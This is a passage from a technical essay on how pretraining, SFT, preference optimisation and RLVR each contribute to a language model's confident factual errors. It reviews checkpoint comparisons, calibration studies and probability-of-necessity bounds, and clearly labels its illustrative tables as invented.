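Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, suggests a different reading. On one measure, where zero means no bias, the OLMo base model scored 0.04 and the T5 base model scored −0.03. After tuning on their usual datasets, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When the researchers swapped the datasets, most OLMo models stayed negative and most T5 models stayed positive. Itzhak and colleagues take this as a sign that tuning brings out latent biases from pretraining. But neither model showed much of this bias before tuning, and its sign after tuning mostly depended on the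 base model. Both stages were needed to produce the bias, so it is a poor candidate for dividing between them.

Liu and colleagues varied two stages more finely. They trained 11 versions of a Llama model with SFT on survey answers, with the share of Democratic opinions rising from 0% to 100%, then trained each version further on the same 11 mixtures. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture made the model's answers balanced, whatever its starting preference. DPO on a balanced mixture left the model close to its starting preference. The removal effect of the first stage therefore depends on which method comes next. Replacing a one-sided first dataset with a balanced one would make almost no difference before another round of SFT, but a large difference before DPO.

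Few researchers can afford to vary pretraining itself, but Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) did so with models of 100 million parameters in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They generated arithmetic problems with different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The pretraining corpus covered one setting thoroughly and included only very simple problems from the other, in a share that varied between models. Every model then received the same reinforcement learning, split equally between the two settings.

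Reinforcement learning failed to teach the rare setting when it made up 0% or 0.1% of the corpus. When the setting made up 1%, the same reinforcement learning taught the models to solve even its hardest problems, which had ten times as many operations as the simple ones in the corpus. The share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts rose by as much as 60 percentage points.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue also studied mid-training, a phase between pretraining and reinforcement learning that uses more focused data. Leaving out a stage normally reduces total training, which could account for some of the difference in performance, so they gave the computation mid-training would have used to reinforcement learning. Models with both mid-training and reinforcement learning still did 10.8 points better on the hardest problems than models with reinforcement learning alone.

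Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, found a similar dependence in seven base models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning applied directly to most of them left scores on a mathematics competition near zero. Mid-training followed by reinforcement learning raised the average over six benchmarks from under 12 to between 29 and 42. Adding science data to mid-training led to gains of 17 to 28 points on a science test during reinforcement learning, while changing the reinforcement learning data made a difference of less than 2 points. A team that varied only the reinforcement learning data might therefore conclude that the choice of data hardly matters.

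These experiments all measured biases, opinions or reasoning over many questions, and none tracked the probability of a single wrong answer. They show that the stages interact strongly enough for the effect of removing one to depend on the rest of the pipeline. Measuring how much removing a stage changes the probability of "Lyon" requires retraining the model that gave that answer.

### The sentence about Lyon

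Suppose the developers run the cheaper experiment, with ten runs from the existing base model. Five use the actual SFT dataset and five use the version with examples of declining to answer. In every run, they sample new answer pairs from the SFT checkpoint, have labellers compare them, train a new reward model and start preference optimisation with a fresh optimiser. Four of the five models trained on the actual dataset make the confident error, and none of the others do. If the choice of dataset made no difference, all four errors would fall in the first group only about 2% of the time (5 of the 210 ways to pick four runs out of ten).

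The developers can then write the following sentence, in which every clause states something that could have changed the result:

Each run started from the existing base model and regenerated the answer pairs, labels and reward model, with five seeds for each SFT dataset. Replacing the actual SFT dataset with one that includes examples of declining to answer lowered the median probability of "Lyon" after the original prompt from 0.98 to 0.50. It also reduced the number of runs with a confident error from four in five to none in five.

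## Comparing checkpoints from successive stages

Few people who investigate an error can afford to retrain even one stage with five seeds. But if the developers saved the model after each stage, anyone with access to the checkpoints can test them all on the Lyon question in a few minutes. Comparing the results gives the step effect of each stage, which is the change from the checkpoint before it to the one after it.

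### Three answers at every checkpoint

The investigator places the same three answers after the prompt at every checkpoint and records the probability of each. The answers are the wrong one that the deployed model gave, the right one and a refusal. Recording only each checkpoint's reply isn't enough, because if the base model replies "Paris", its confidence in "Paris" doesn't show the probability it gave "Lyon". If an answer has several tokens, the investigator adds their log-probabilities, and the token at which the names first differ matters most. Refusals can be worded in many ways, so it is safer to score several and add their probabilities.

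The prompt should also be the same at every checkpoint. Since most base models have had little training on the chat format used for users' questions, the investigator should score everything twice, once in that format and once as plain text.

The table gives invented results for the Lyon error with one prompt. The rest of the base model's probability goes to other cities.

| Checkpoint | "Lyon" | "Nantes" | "I don't know" | Log ratio, Lyon to Nantes | Log ratio, Lyon to "I don't know" |
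|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.269 | 0.030 | 0.002 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| SFT checkpoint | 0.731 | 0.001 | 0.268 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| Final model | 0.982 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 5.5 | 5.1 |

"Lyon" passes 0.95 during preference optimisation, so that stage looks like the one that strengthened the mistake. But Lyon's lead over Nantes grew by 4.4 during SFT and then shrank by 1.1. What preference optimisation did was to make refusing very unlikely again, after SFT had made it fairly common. Someone who scored only "Lyon" would have missed this. (For the last step, β times the change in a log ratio is the difference in implicit reward between the two answers.)

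The right answer can be hard to track across checkpoints. Huang and colleagues examined a tuned Mistral 7B model's confident errors and checked where the right answer ranked among the possible first tokens. Its median rank was 6 on TriviaQA but 42 on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. A token ranked 42nd has a tiny probability, and an investigator may learn little from seeing that probability double between checkpoints.

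### Why the steps always add up

An untrained network gives "Lyon" a probability near zero, so the step effects in the table are 0.269 for pretraining, 0.462 for SFT and 0.251 for preference optimisation. They sum to 0.982, but this doesn't show that the error can be divided among the stages, as the original question asked. Each intermediate checkpoint ends one step and begins the next, so its probability cancels out of the sum. The steps would therefore add up to the total change in probability whatever their sizes, even if the stages interacted strongly.

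Each step effect depends on the training that came before it. In an earlier example, the same SFT data raised the probability of "Lyon" by 0.462 after one pretraining corpus and lowered it by 0.15 after another. A step effect also leaves out how a stage changes the effects of later stages. When Ren and Sutherland added rejected answers to the SFT data, the SFT checkpoint got slightly worse but the final model got better.

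The step effect equals the removal effect only for the last stage, provided that stage is left out and not replaced. The checkpoint before the last stage is the model without it. For the Lyon model, skipping preference optimisation would have left "Lyon" at 0.731, and the removal effect is 0.251. There is no saved checkpoint of the model that skipping SFT would have produced.

Huang and colleagues measured this for DPO. They started from an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, which made 1,615 confident errors on 22,267 factual questions, and trained it on 3,000 preference pairs. It made 1,630 confident errors after one pass through the pairs and 2,409 after eight. Leaving out the eight passes would therefore have avoided a net 794 confident errors.

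They also tried a modified DPO loss that stops rewarding the model for widening the gap between a pair of responses once the gap reaches a ceiling, which is lower when the reference model was uncertain. Eight passes with this loss led to 1,559 confident errors, so replacing standard DPO with the modified version had a removal effect of 850. Measuring this effect required training another model, whereas the 794 came from the existing checkpoint before DPO.

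### Confident errors in the Tulu 3 checkpoints

In the same work, Huang and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of successive stages. They put the 22,267 questions, drawn from PopQA and TriviaQA, to four public Tulu 3 checkpoints: the base model (Llama 3.1 8B) and the models after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, so differences in length can explain little of the change.

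| Checkpoint | Confident errors | Confident right answers | First-token entropy | First-token margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.28% (63) | 6.49% | 3.625 | 1.256 |
| SFT | 1.16% (258) | 13.25% | 2.818 | 1.465 |
| DPO | 2.79% (621) | 21.29% | 2.150 | 1.776 |
| RLVR | 3.83% (852) | 24.62% | 1.936 | 2.024 |

Confident errors increased at every stage, and the final model made more than 13 times as many as the base model. The probabilities also became more concentrated throughout, as first-token entropy fell and the margin between the top two tokens grew.

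Confident right answers increased too, and by far more in absolute terms. About 84% of the extra answers that passed the 0.95 threshold were right. Even so, the threshold became less reliable. About 4% of the base model's confident answers were wrong, as one would hope for answers rated 0.95 or above, compared with 13% of the final model's.

Which stage did the most? The next table divides the total change between the base model and the final model, using five measures.

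| Measure | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident errors, in percentage points | 25% | 46% | 29% |
| Confident errors, in log ratios | 54% | 34% | 12% |
| Share of confident answers that are wrong | 42% | 38% | 20% |
| First-token entropy | 48% | 40% | 13% |
| First-token margin | 27% | 40% | 32% |

DPO has the largest effect on two of the measures and SFT on the other three. DPO added 363 confident errors, more than either of the other stages, but SFT multiplied a small number by four while DPO multiplied a larger one by 2.4. Percentage points are useful for estimating how many more wrong answers will get past a confidence filter, while log ratios fit the view that each stage multiplies the rate it inherits. The checkpoint data don't determine which scale to use, so a statement such as "DPO caused most of the increase" is incomplete without the scale.

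Huang and colleagues had two annotators review 500 confident errors from five other tuned models, and the annotators confirmed that 493 were real errors. The doubtful cases included "Woodstock" for Winston Churchill's birthplace, where the answer key had Blenheim Palace, which is in Woodstock.

Their tables are harder to reconcile with one another. In the main comparison, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B falls from 55.3% to 45.6% after Meta's instruction tuning. For the same two checkpoints, the figures in the breakdown by dataset imply a rise from 39.3% to 51.3%. The counts of confident errors also differ, rising from 38 to 596 in the main comparison and from 23 to 672 in the breakdown.

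The large increase appears in both, so its direction seems reliable, but its size is much less certain. The base model has 63, 38 or 23 confident errors depending on the table. If the Tulu 3 comparison had started from 23 instead of 63, SFT's share would have risen from 25% to 28% measured in percentage points, and from 54% to 67% measured in log ratios, which are very sensitive to a small starting number.

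### Answer length in the Zephyr checkpoints

Huang and colleagues made the same comparison for Zephyr, an open chat model built on Mistral 7B.

| Checkpoint | Confident errors | Average length of wrong answers, in tokens | First-token entropy | First-token margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 186 | 3.2 | 3.148 | 1.586 |
| SFT | 13 | 12.5 | 1.981 | 1.466 |
| DPO | 655 | 40.9 | 0.698 | 3.847 |

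Taken at face value, SFT nearly eliminated confident errors and DPO then increased them fiftyfold. The step effects are −173 for SFT and +642 for DPO, or −37% and 137% of the total increase.

Most of this pattern probably comes from the SFT checkpoint's full-sentence answers, whose filler words lower the average token probability. At a threshold of 0.80, where the filler words matter less, the SFT checkpoint made 1,473 confident errors and the base model made 1,341, so the step effect of SFT is +132.

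The DPO model's answers were even longer, yet more of them passed 0.95, so length cannot explain the jump after DPO. The model's wording had also become predictable, so it no longer lowered the average and obscured the model's confidence. It is therefore unclear how much of the jump came from greater confidence in the wrong fact and how much from more uniform phrasing.

Huang and colleagues also measure entropy at the first token, where answer length has no effect, and they treat its fall as evidence that training concentrated the probabilities at the point where the answer is determined. That works for Tulu 3, whose answers mostly consist of the name alone. In the Zephyr line, answers are sentences that often begin with "The", so low entropy at the first token may only mean that the model usually begins the same way. The two first-token measures also give conflicting results for SFT, since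 entropy fell sharply while the margin shrank slightly. For one known error such as "Lyon", the investigator can avoid the problem by fixing the words before the city and scoring only the token that names it.

### How much of the change is the prompt

Chat models normally receive a question inside a chat template, a set of markers showing who is speaking, while base models normally receive plain text with a few worked examples. If each model is tested in its usual format, the prompts differ as well as the weights.

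To separate these effects, Huang and colleagues also gave three tuned models the questions without the template. The last column shows how much of the increase in confident errors remained.

| Model | Base model, plain text with examples | Tuned model, bare question | Tuned model, chat template | Share of the increase that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 | 15% |
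| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 | 34% |

They conclude that changes in the weights account for most of the overconfidence. By these counts, that is true only of Mistral, and by a small margin. In log ratios, the weights account for a larger share of the increase, at 80%, 50% and 61%. The choice of scale matters here for the same reason as before.

The bare question also differed from the base model's prompt, although Huang and colleagues describe the two as identical. The base model's prompt included an instruction to give only the name and two worked examples. Without these, a tuned model may answer in a full sentence, which lowers its measured confidence, so the test could understate the effect of the weights. No one tested the base model with the chat template, which would be necessary to find out whether the template and the weights interact.

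Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, ran a cleaner version of this test on six pairs of base and tuned models. Without the template, both models in a pair received the same prompt. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, so every answer was a single letter and answer length couldn't affect the results. The average calibration error was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the tuned models without the template and 0.220 with it. Tuning accounts for 83% of the total increase, though the share ranged from 43% for Llama 3.1 70B to nearly all for a small Qwen3 model. The experiment treats everything after pretraining as one step, so it can't separate SFT from preference optimisation.

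Prompt format can matter far more for other behaviour. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, compared a small OLMo 2 model's checkpoints on how they describe themselves, for example when asked whether they are conscious. SFT made it normal for the model to speak as an AI, and preference optimisation then suppressed its other claims about itself. But without the chat template, the tuned checkpoints largely reverted to the base model's behaviour. An investigator using only plain prompts might have concluded that the later stages did very little.

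Accuracy has the same problem. For Tulu 3.1, a close relative of the models above, *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports MMLU accuracy of 41.5% for the base model, 60.4% after SFT and 63.8% after DPO. SFT's step effect is therefore 19 points. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured 62.8% on MMLU for Llama 3.1 8B, the base model of the Tulu 3 line, and against that baseline the same SFT score would be a drop of about two points. Much of the apparent gain from SFT may reflect the base model's difficulty with a particular prompt.

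### When SFT improves calibration

In the Tulu 3 line, SFT quadrupled confident errors. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that SFT produces well-calibrated confidence while DPO and reinforcement learning damage it. They argue that SFT fits the model's probabilities to the frequencies in its training data, whereas the other two methods push probability towards whatever earns a reward or wins a comparison.

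Researchers trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same seven tasks, each with a different method. For classification tasks, confidence was the probability the model assigned to its chosen label. For open questions, the model answered and then judged whether its answer was correct, and confidence was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
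|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT did best on every measure, but reinforcement learning and DPO also lowered the calibration error relative to the starting point. Only DPO lowered AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower calibration errors to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays just as extreme.

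The starting model had already been through all the usual training stages, ending with reinforcement learning, and was badly overconfident. On TriviaQA without supporting documents, it made confident errors about its own answers on at least 15% of questions, judging by the average confidence and accuracy in each tenth of the data. After SFT, the figure was at most 0.25%. A base model that is already well calibrated has much less room to improve.

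The SFT data also differed. Xie and colleagues used training questions from the same tasks they later tested, along with examples in which the model had to judge right and wrong answers. They assume in their theoretical argument that the training data resemble the task, which was true here. Tulu 3's SFT data are a broad mixture of instructions, which gives the model no such practice at judging its knowledge of obscure people. The DPO comparison was unusual too, because the rejected answer to open questions was an empty string, so the model learned to prefer a correct answer over no answer rather than over a wrong one.

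So the two results are compatible. SFT on general instructions made a calibrated base model more overconfident, and SFT on the test tasks made an overconfident chat model better calibrated. Neither result isolates the effect of SFT in general. The second design has one advantage over a sequence of checkpoints in that all three methods started from the same model, so the differences between the three rows compare alternatives for the last stage.

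### Confidence before and after reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers must choose when to measure confidence. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems using SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. They measured confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were. The stages in their "three-stage" analysis are before, during and after reasoning, not stages of training.

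Before reasoning began, confidence after distillation best predicted which problems the model would solve, with an average AUROC of 0.644. After reinforcement learning, the AUROC was 0.320, worse than chance, so the model tended to be more confident about problems it went on to fail. During reasoning, however, SFT gave the most useful signal for abandoning weak attempts.

Once the solutions were complete, confidence was a better guide to correctness in the model trained with reinforcement learning than in the other two. Li and colleagues took a majority vote among the most confident tenth of each model's solutions. Compared with a vote among all the solutions, this raised the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the accuracy of the other two by about five points. Towards the end, the distilled model even became more confident in its wrong solutions than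 in its right ones.

These results come from one starting model and four mathematics tests, but the difficulty applies to the Lyon error too. If each checkpoint generates reasoning before naming a city, the probability of "Lyon" depends on that reasoning. The investigator can isolate the final choice of city by giving every checkpoint the same reasoning, or include changes in the reasoning by having each checkpoint generate its own many times and averaging the results.

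When checkpoints are asked to judge an answer, their confidence can also depend on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed tuned models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own reply than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. On MMLU, the average difference was 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for verbal ratings such as "high". GPT-5.2, a proprietary OpenAI model, showed the same tendency.

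Only one of the four options on an MMLU question can be correct, so confidence in them should sum to 100%. Depending on the method, the sum averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. Plain text given to a base model has no such roles. If an investigator asks the base model about "Lyon" in plain text and asks the final model about "Lyon" as its own earlier reply, part of the difference will come from who seems to have given the answer. Scoring the probability of the answer itself avoids this.

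### What the rates imply about one error

Suppose someone has a confident error from the Tulu 3 DPO checkpoint but knows only the overall rates of confident error, 1.16% before DPO and 2.79% after. How likely is it that the error was not a confident one before DPO?

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, study this kind of question. They define the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a cause, given that both the cause and the outcome did occur. If a is the rate of the outcome with the cause and b is the lower rate without it, then

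(a − b)/a ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(a, 1 − b)/a.

Robins and Greenland published these bounds in 1989. The formula requires the groups with and without the cause to be otherwise comparable, which they are here because both checkpoints answered the same questions. For DPO, the lower bound is (2.79 − 1.16)/2.79, or 58%, and the upper bound is 100%.

The SFT checkpoint made 258 confident errors and the DPO checkpoint made 621. If all 258 persisted after DPO, the other 363 were new, which is 58% of 621. If DPO removed all 258, all 621 were new. The rates are therefore consistent with any share of new errors from 58% to 100%.

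Epidemiologists often treat the lower bound as the exact answer. Tian and Pearl show that this requires assuming that the cause never prevents the outcome. That assumption is plausible for smoking and lung cancer, but a training stage can easily create some errors while correcting others or making the model less sure of them. In the Zephyr line, at least 173 of the base model's 186 confident errors no longer counted as confident after SFT, though longer answers may explain many of these changes.

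The same calculation gives bounds for the other stages. At least 76% of the SFT checkpoint's confident errors were not confident errors in the base model, and at least 27% of the final model's were not confident errors before RLVR. Each percentage refers to a different checkpoint's errors, so the two aren't shares of a common total. Comparing the final model directly with the base model gives a much narrower range, from 93% to 100%. Nearly all of the final model's confident errors therefore became confident errors after pretraining, though the base model may already have favoured the same wrong answers.

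According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often used a similar rule, holding an exposure responsible for an illness if it more than doubled the risk, since the probability of necessity is then above one half. DPO passes this test because it multiplied the rate by 2.4. RLVR multiplied it by only 1.37, so the rates alone can't show that a given error more probably than not depended on it.

Dividing the questions into groups can narrow the bounds. Suppose confident errors about people rose from 100 to 500 during DPO, while those about everything else fell from 158 to 121. At least 400 of the 621 errors after DPO must then be new, which raises the lower bound from 58% to 64%. Smaller groups can narrow the range further. Tian and Pearl discuss Freedman and Stark's objection that population rates may not settle the case of one plaintiff because they leave out that person's particular characteristics.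 If every relevant detail were included, the probability would become 0 or 1.

Doctors can't observe the same person both with and without an exposure, but both checkpoints can answer the same question. Recording both answers to each question therefore replaces the bounds with a count. The totals in the table are real, but the four inner cells are invented to show what such records might look like.

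| | Confident error after DPO | No confident error after DPO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confident error before DPO** | 190 | 68 | 258 |
| **No confident error before DPO** | 431 | 21,578 | 22,009 |
| **Total** | 621 | 21,646 | 22,267 |

Here 431 of the 621 confident errors (69%) were new, and DPO also removed 68 old ones. The records should include the model's answers, since it can be confidently wrong about the same question twice but name a different city each time. The Tulu 3 checkpoints are public, so anyone with the hardware to run an 8-billion-parameter model can measure the real numbers.
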